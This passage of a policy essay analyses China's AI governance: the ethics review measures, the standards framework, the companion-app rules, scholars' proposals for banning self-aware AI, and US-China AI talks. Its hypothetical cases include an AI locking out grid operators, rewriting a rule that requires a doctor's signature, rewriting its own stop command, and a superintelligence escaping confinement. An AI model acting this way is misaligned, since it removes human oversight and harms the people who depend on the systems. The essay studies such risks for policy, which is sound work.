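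The Framework is not binding. The regulator calls it a "technical document" in the announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. It may still lead to rules, because TC260 turns its frameworks into standards quickly. Four months after the first version, it had drafted a list of the standards needed, and within another nine months some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. But labelling is much easier to standardise than control. An inspector can see whether a video carries a label, but there is no agreed way to test whether a model would shut down when ordered to in untested circumstances.

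### Ethics review

The measures for reviewing the ethics of AI projects come closest to making controllability a legal requirement. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments released a draft in August 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence A Brave New World* (2025). They published the final text on 3 April 2026, but it is dated 20 March and took effect on a trial basis that day. The measures cover research and development in China that may put human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development at risk.

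Because the review begins with research, it reaches further back than a rule on products, much as He Huaihong, Wang and Zhang wanted. A company that wanted to develop the medical AI described above would go through roughly these stages:

1. It submits its plan, with the algorithms, the sources of data, the intended users, an assessment of the risks and a plan for emergencies.
2. An ethics committee meets, with at least five members from different fields. It normally has 30 days to approve the project, reject it, or ask for changes and review it again.
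3. Outside experts re-examine the decision if the project is on a special list. Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* reports that mandatory expert review covers highly autonomous decision systems in settings where safety or health is at risk, so the medical AI would probably qualify.
4. The committee makes its final decision in the light of the experts' opinion.
5. It checks the project again, generally at least every six months for projects on the list and every twelve for others. It can suspend or end the work.

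Controllability is one of six things the committee looks at. According to the Chinese text of the measures, this means checking whether the system can cope with open environments, extreme conditions and interference, whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the developer has made plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies.

A committee applying these questions should reject some machines that Zhao would allow. If it foresaw that the power-grid program would lock out its operators, it should reject the program because users could no longer intervene. But a system that rewrites its own rules could pass these questions as long as its users can stop it. The emphasis on users is odd, because a chatbot under a swindler's complete control would satisfy the second question. Other parts of the review would have to address the fraud.

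The last question is only whether plans exist, so a careless committee could approve a poor one. Most committees will belong to the organisation whose project they are judging, and an employee who votes to stop the company's most important project takes a risk, even though the ministries require measures to protect the committee's independence. An organisation without a suitable committee can use an outside review centre.

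Liu Yidong's test is stricter, because no benefit can make up for harm that people cannot control. Under the measures, committees judge whether a project's risks are reasonable given its benefits. This approach is usual in medical research and works well there, because a bad trial harms a limited number of patients. It works less well when people could permanently lose control, because an optimistic enough developer can always promise benefits large enough to make the risk seem reasonable.

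Projects can skip the outside experts if they already fall under registration or approval rules that include ethical requirements, and the ministries name generative AI as an area where this may apply. The most capable chatbots might therefore avoid the re-examination that the medical AI faces. Under the older rules, recommendation algorithms need registration and a safety assessment if they can influence public opinion or mobilise society, as the law firm Han Kun (2026) explains in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. That test concerns a system's effect on an audience, so it would not cover a powerful system used only inside a laboratory.

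Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* compares the continuing checks with the regulation of medicines. The comparison fits the procedure better than it fits current practice. In May the industry ministry began a pilot programme in selected regions to work out how review should operate. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the growing risks behind the programme, and both are problems with AI that people already use.

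### Machines that only seem to have a mind

China's rules on human-like interaction services, such as AI companions, also address emotional dependence. They took effect on 15 July 2026. In its December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration wanted providers to tell users clearly that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their humanlike custom agents.

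These rules almost reverse Wei Yidong's proposal, since he recommends imitating a mind and they restrict it. The regulator does not have to know whether a companion app feels affection, because a lonely user can come to depend on it either way. Since the rules cover how a system behaves and not whether it is self-aware, they would not stop a company from building a self-aware machine that didn't act like a person.

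They are also binding, unlike the Framework, and companies changed their products because of them. An app that millions of people use is easier to regulate than a machine that may never exist, because the regulator can read complaints, inspect the app and order changes. Regulators won't have such evidence about a superintelligence until somebody builds it or something close to it.

China had no general AI law in the spring of 2026. Han Kun describes a set of departmental rules based on broader laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. The penalties for breaking the ethics measures also come from such laws. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but dropped it from the 2025 plan and promised more generally to advance legislation for the healthy development of AI. Departmental rules would be poorly suited to a permanent cap, because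 ministries can rewrite them when their priorities change.

### The proposals beside the rules

| | Feared event | Object regulated | Instrument | Who decides | May development continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | A self-aware machine escapes human rule | All-capable AI that can reflect on itself | Prohibition | A world authority that does not yet exist | Yes, up to that point |
| Liu Yidong | Knowledge leads to a catastrophe | High-risk research | Licences, pauses | National or international licensing bodies | Only if people can control the harm |
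| Zeng | Superintelligence arrives before it is safe | The pace of development | Slowdown, international coordination | Developers and governments | Yes, more slowly |
| Framework 2.0 | AI leaps ahead and competes for control (among many other risks) | AI systems throughout their life | Advice, tests, emergency switches | Developers and users, with regulators to adapt the advice | Yes |
| Ethics measures | Harm to people, public order or the environment | AI research and development projects | Review before and during the work | The organisation's committee, sometimes with outside experts | Yes, if the committee approves |
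| Rules on human-like services | Users become dependent | AI that imitates people | Duties on providers | The internet regulator | Yes, with safeguards |

Zhao and the officials also mean different things by human control. Zhao fears domination by a small class, so a machine that obeys its owners would not reassure him. The official principle requires only that some authorised person be in charge. Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI might escape human control, "and therefore the party's". A translators' note to the draft ethics rules, MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, says that one purpose of the review is to confirm that technology does not undermine the Party-led social order. A superintelligence that perfectly obeyed authorised people could therefore meet the official standard even if they used it to shut out everyone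 else, which Zhao would consider a disaster.

The disagreement over national sovereignty is just as large. TC260 supports an international institution within the United Nations to coordinate AI governance, which is close to what Zeng wants, but it also lists protecting national sovereignty among its principles. An institution that respected sovereignty could share warnings and test results, but Zhao's ban requires one that can enter a laboratory even when its government refuses.

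### A cap or a licence?

One could argue that China already has a cap in all but name. If AI must always remain under human control, nobody may build a machine that people cannot control. Zhao says that self-aware, all-capable AI is such a machine, and the ban follows:

1. AI must always remain under human control.
2. People could not keep a self-aware, all-capable AI under control.
3. Therefore nobody may build one.

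The official documents support the first line but not the second. TC260 recommends circuit breakers for a self-aware AI, which leaves open the possibility that they would work. Zeng comes closer to the second line, but he hopes for a machine that is good without being controlled. That hope is hard to reconcile with the official principle, because a kind but disobedient AI would violate it.

The opposite reading is that controllability permits anything that somebody has judged controllable. Five machines show how far this differs from Zhao's ban:

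| Machine | Zhao's ban | The controllability test in ethics review |
|---|---|---|
| A board-game program that corrects its own rules | Allows it, because it is not all-capable | Should pass, since the player can switch it off |
| A power-grid program that locks out its operators | Allows it | Should fail |
| A medical AI that prescribes without asking | Allows it | May pass, probably after expert review |
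| The same AI after it replaces the rule about a doctor's signature | Forbids it | Should fail if doctors cannot restore the rule |
| An all-capable AI that can rewrite its rules but always stops on command | Forbids it | Could pass |

Zhao would say that the last machine is impossible, because an AI that can rewrite all its rules can also rewrite the one that makes it stop. The developer will say that its machine is an exception. The effect of a controllability rule then depends largely on who has to prove their case. If developers had to prove that an advanced AI would always stop, few could do so, and the rule would work as a cap. The rule would usually allow development to go ahead if regulators had to prove that the AI would not stop, because they could rarely do so before an accident.

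The ethics measures put the burden on the developer, but it is light. The developer must supply an assessment and plans, and the committee must find the risks reasonable. The Framework calls for tests but doesn't specify what result should end a project. Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives more weight to the opportunities of development than to the risks, in both rhetoric and practice. The second reading is therefore closer to how the rules work at present, although a committee can withdraw its approval. Withdrawal would stop further work in China, but not the use of a copy that had already left the developer's premises.

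The rules could become much stricter without a new law. The industry and science ministries control the list of projects that need expert re-examination, and can change it whenever they think it necessary. If they added any AI able to rewrite its own goals, which Gao Wen said he would restrict, every such project in China would need the approval of outside experts unless it qualified for the exemption. The experts could ask the developer to show that the system would stop when told to. The ministries would only have to be willing to let the experts reject projects, without deciding what self-awareness is or claiming that it can never be safe.

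## Why have the proposals had little effect on policy?

China's leaders want AI to spread quickly, and they suspect that Americans who call for restraint want to hold China back. China's leaders can also promise to keep AI controllable, which acknowledges the worry about self-aware machines without banning them. These are probably the main reasons the proposals have had little effect. Most of the proposals are also hard for officials to act on because they name no test that an inspector could apply and no agency to apply it.

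### Signs of influence

A national ban would be the plainest sign that the proposals had worked, but there are weaker ones.

| Sign | What is visible so far | What its absence would prove |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on self-aware AI | None in the national plans, principles and ethics measures described above | A lot, since a ban has to be public to work |
| A limit on research | Ethics committees can stop a single project, but the measures put no kind of AI off limits | A good deal, though officials can discourage work without announcing it |
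| A citation in an official document | Chinese plans and principles rarely name the scholars behind an idea | Very little |
| A seat on a drafting body | Huang Tiejun, who signed the 2023 pause letter, co-wrote a paper for a Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting project | Little, since a member can lose the argument |

By the first two signs, the proposals have failed so far. The other two are harder to judge, because ministries draft rules largely in private. TC260's 2024 warning about self-aware AI might owe something to Zhao, but the committee could have written it without reading him. The committee's other fears, such as AI seeking power, are standard in English-language writing on AI risk, whereas Zhao writes about reflection, language and Gödel.

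### Two papers close to officials

Papers by people who study or work near officials may show an influence that is not visible in official documents. One such writer, Weng Chunlu, is a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), he asks how to prevent an AI "Chernobyl". He argues that in ordinary risk management, people watch a danger develop and then deal with the result. For AI, he wants them also to examine the machine that causes the danger and the harm it may pass on to later generations.

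Two of his proposals would restrict advanced AI:

- **Safety thresholds.** A threshold is the point beyond which people could no longer control a particular system. Weng thinks any fixed threshold would soon be too strict or too lax. He would keep adjusting it in the light of the system's internal state, its surroundings and past accidents, and developers would have to justify each change to outside reviewers.
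- **Worst-case design.** Designers should treat a loss of control as certain to happen, however unlikely it seems. Important systems would have a physical cut-off that works independently of the software, like the device that trips an electrical circuit. Models that can write code by themselves would face monthly audits, and developers would be liable for life.

Weng says that AI designed this way would carry a stamp reading, in effect, "lose control and self-destruct". This is very close to Zhao's detonator. Weng also includes a simple offline system, which Zhao's device lacks, to keep a city's water and electricity running when the main AI fails. But he cites Zhao only in his literature review, for the near and distant worries in the 2018 essay. He does not discuss a prohibition, and he insists that worst-case design does not restrict technical progress.

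Weng's article is a student's work rather than a Party position, and parts of it would be as hard to carry out as Zhao's ban. For example, Weng wants any region that detects an extreme danger to be able to freeze functions of similar systems worldwide. The United States and China would each have to let the other's warnings shut down its own models.

The other paper is a Fudan University report for a forum at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe superintelligence (ASI) as AI that has first-person experience and knows how to preserve itself. They cite Zhao's idea of an "ontological event", one that gives human life and thought a new starting point, but not his prohibition. They expect a confined superintelligence would soon escape.

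Yang and colleagues prefer ethical contracts between people and machines, under which a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public would settle any conflict that the AI could not resolve. An "Ethicist AI" would look for gaps in the contracts and call all parties together to revise them. They plan six months of preparation, a year of regional trials and worldwide expansion by the end of the third year.

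When the parties revise a contract, a person who has refused all technological enhancement would have the same vote as a superintelligence. The reasoning is that a machine far stronger than people has no motive to obey a command. But a program can copy itself, and a million copies might claim a million votes. Equal votes also conflict with the official principle that people keep the final say, which the committee is supposed to protect.

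The Fudan report has better connections to policy than Zhao's essays. Its advisers include Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, and it describes its work as urgent because of the 2026 ethics review measures. Scholars with such connections can evidently discuss self-aware superintelligence in public, so a taboo on the subject does not explain why proposals for a cap have made no progress.

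### Growth and the case against early rules

Yang and colleagues also show how far the state's goals can shape ethical advice. They sort ethical issues by their effect on innovation, with the final aim of making China a leading power in science and technology. They say issues that promote innovation should lead to laws and issues that hinder it call for prudence, while engineers should handle those they can solve, such as privacy. A permanent cap on the most advanced AI would fit this scheme badly, whatever its ethical merits.

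The government also promotes wide use of AI in its economic plans. Under the AI Plus initiative of August 2025, the State Council aims for adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Officials who have to meet these targets have a reason to dislike rules that delay AI agents. The Bulgarian news site Vesti reports that Beijing sees faster AI development as a way to raise industrial productivity and backs companies such as Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek.

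But the Chinese government sometimes bans or restricts profitable technology. In 2021 it outlawed cryptocurrency trading, cracked down on mining, and limited children's online games to three hours a week. Neither industry mattered much to its plans for manufacturing or science, while AI matters a great deal. The pursuit of growth therefore better explains why Zeng's slowdown failed than why Zhao's ban did, since Zhao would allow nearly all the AI that factories and hospitals now want to buy. His ban would hold back growth more if the next gains in productivity came from systems that redesign themselves.

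Some lawyers also oppose early regulation. In June 2026, Sun Xiaoxia, who heads a digital law institute at Zhejiang University, published *中国人工智能立法* in *Twenty-First Century*, a journal of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. He opposes the common demand for early, strict and general regulation. China has said it will work towards drafting an AI law, and Sun does not want "risk anxiety" to dominate it.

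Sun divides the Chinese word for intelligence (智能) into its two characters. *Neng* (能) is what a system can do and how fast, and *zhi* (智) is its judgement, which includes understanding, reasoning and correcting its own mistakes. He thinks that many dangers come from systems with a lot of ability and little judgement, especially when people use them for work that needs both. For example, a highly autonomous model that cannot explain its decisions may do little harm in a game but a great deal in a hospital.

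The law should therefore suit the task and the technology's stage of development. In medicine, driving and military use, Sun would require ability and judgement to meet safety standards together, with strict liability and constant monitoring. In media and industry, he would let efficiency come first as long as companies respected copyright, truth and workers' rights. He warns that sorting AI only by its field of use, as he thinks European law does, may regulate immature systems too much and highly autonomous ones too little.

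Sun doesn't name any of the philosophers who want a limit, but his diagnosis is nearly the opposite of Zhao's. He thinks the real sign of judgement is the ability to notice and correct one's own errors, and he wants machines to have more of that ability. He would see progress in the imaginary board-game program that Jiang treats as a warning.

One of Sun's arguments against risk anxiety is weak. He says that people who worry about AI tend to imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence all arriving together, although several events are less likely to happen together than any one of them alone. This is correct, but a regulator has to prepare for any serious risk that might happen. If there are five independent risks, each with a 10 per cent chance, then

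- all five happen with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent
- at least one happens with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent

Nobody can directly verify whether an AI has a mind, so he argues, more convincingly, that the law should rely on what people can observe, such as whether they can audit the system and whether somebody supervises it. A legislator who accepts this has little reason to set a limit at self-awareness.

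### Rivalry with the United States

The call for restraint that Beijing publicly answered in September 2026 came from an American, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In an essay published on 12 September, he urged leading laboratories to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

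Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Vesti presents Guo's reply as a rejection of the slowdown itself. It may have been, but he may also have been objecting only to Amodei's hostility to China.

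Amodei's plan would have been hard for any Chinese government to accept. If American companies are a year ahead and both countries slow down equally, the Americans keep their lead, and the chip restrictions make it harder for China to catch up later. On the day Guo spoke, Donald Trump expressed the opposite fear, calling efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

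Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had published his own warning the day before Guo's reply. He said that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political system, ideology and critical infrastructure, and he accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. People who fear AI mainly because an enemy may have it usually want their own country to have more of it.

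Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, because enemies have agreed to give up weapons before. The United States and the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, though the Soviet Union then broke it. Armies also have little use for a weapon that questions its orders, so they should lose less from a ban on reflective AI than from a general slowdown. Zeng asks for a slowdown without chip restrictions, so Beijing's complaint about Amodei does not apply to him.

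### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The Chinese and US governments have meanwhile begun to discuss AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their negotiators discussed it during trade talks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. At the White House on 24 September, according to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should use their different strengths instead of guarding against each other. He proposed further talks on AI's risks and benefits. The White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

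The dialogue's name is misleading, because Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Xinhua's account of their next meeting, Trump lists super intelligence with farm products and energy as an area for cooperation, while Xi speaks of artificial intelligence. The dialogue is therefore not specifically about the machines that Zhao and Zeng fear.

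By late November it had led to a few modest results:

- **A warning channel.** The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two governments were setting up a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents to each other, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).
- **Exchanges on testing.** Bessent also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.
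- **Military decisions.** After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. The source for this is The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, no written statement from the talks included the agreement.
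- **Minimum limits.** Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least some limits on AI. When a reporter asked what the minimum was, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

None of this stops anyone from building a particular kind of AI. The military agreement comes closest to a limit, and it goes further than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and Joe Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But a human can be involved without deciding much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make.

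The exchanges on testing could eventually matter more. Two governments that want to limit dangerous AI need to agree on how to recognise it, and agreeing on tests would be a start. Shared tests would help Zeng's proposal more than Zhao's, since governments would need a way to decide when development is safe enough to continue after a slowdown.

The competition has continued. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures and that the meeting brought no major breakthrough.

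### A promise that costs little

According to Xinhua, Xi said in Shenzhen that China and the United States should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Trump could agree to something similar because neither man had to say which AI systems would violate that principle. Within China, the same principle lets officials acknowledge a danger like the one Zhao describes while developers continue their work.

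The principle that AI should be "controllable" entered national policy in 2017, before Zhao's 2018 essay on AI's near and distant dangers, so officials did not invent it to put him off. But it was already available when the worry about self-awareness reached the standards committee. Officials could fit emergency switches and regular tests into the existing policy, whereas a ban would have required them to argue that some AI can never be safe.

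The principle may also help the proposals in the long run, because supporters of a cap would only have to persuade officials that people cannot control self-aware AI. That would be easier than persuading them to adopt a new principle.

### What officials could use

Even a sympathetic official would have trouble turning most of the proposals into rules. China's binding AI rules mostly cover things an inspector can see. Nobody can check for self-awareness in a comparable way, and Zhao does not name an agency that would look for it.

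The lack of a test does not explain why no official plan includes even an aspiration to avoid self-aware AI, since "controllable" is also vague and still became a national principle. Liu Yidong's licensing scheme included a practical mechanism, but it has had no more visible effect than Zhao's ban.

Zhao's proposal is also handicapped by its reliance on a tianxia order. Officials can object to such an order on grounds of sovereignty, and they can put off his ban indefinitely by waiting for other countries. But Wei Hui's proposal, modeled on the laws on cloning, would need only national legislation. He made it in 2017, before Zhao's essay, and China still has no such law for AI.

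The choice of advisers may also matter. Gao Wen, who opposes a general slowdown, sits on a national advisory committee and took part in the same engineering project as Huang. Philosophers seem to have less access. According to the Fudan report, the two Chinese members of the UN's scientific panel on AI are Song Haitao and Wang Jian. Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business. However, the UN appointed the panel, so its membership is weak evidence of whom Beijing listens to.

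Not all engineers oppose restraint. Zeng and Wei Hui are computer scientists, and Andrew Yao signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. A technical committee also wrote the official warning about self-awareness. Engineers' influence may explain why the official response consists of switches and tests, but it does not show that engineers ignored the danger.

### Does Chinese philosophy calm the fear?

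Song attributes the relative calm about AI in China to philosophical traditions that do not put humans above everything else. In the Book of Changes, people stand between heaven and earth and flourish by following nature. Buddhists count humans as one kind of sentient being among many, and Daoists are used to the idea of immortals. People who have never thought of humans as supreme may be less shocked by a machine that surpasses them.

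She adds two other reasons. The Book of Changes treats constant change as normal, so an uncertain future is less alarming. All three traditions also teach people to examine themselves first, which leads many Chinese philosophers to say that humans must behave better before they can build moral AI.

These traditions can also support the opposite conclusion. Song acknowledges that respect for nature may sometimes mean suppressing AI. She writes that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family bonds at the centre of their ethics. Zhao takes his rule of shengsheng from the Book of Changes, the same work that Song cites for its acceptance of change.

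Government policy is even harder to explain in this way. Song says that human-centred thinking remains common in rapidly industrialising China. Xi told Trump in September that AI should put people first and serve human progress. Officials who insist on permanent human control over machines do not seem indifferent to humanity's position.

Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times, gives more weight to trust in institutions. He thinks the Chinese are calm about AI because they expect the institutions that managed industrialisation to manage it too. This explanation fits the official preference for supervision better than one based on beliefs about nature. But Krikke also contrasts Western thinkers, who debate whether general AI should exist, with Chinese policymakers, who ask how to make it serve stability and productivity. This compares two different groups, and some Chinese thinkers have also spent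 years debating whether it should exist.

Fear of AI is more prominent in the United States than in China, but a ban is no closer there. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a ban on superintelligence. But at the summit in Shenzhen a few days earlier, Trump had rejected anything that would "control or stifle" the technology and taken pride in America's lead. Since neither country has a cap on AI, their shared interest in growth and their rivalry probably explain the lack of one better than their philosophies do.
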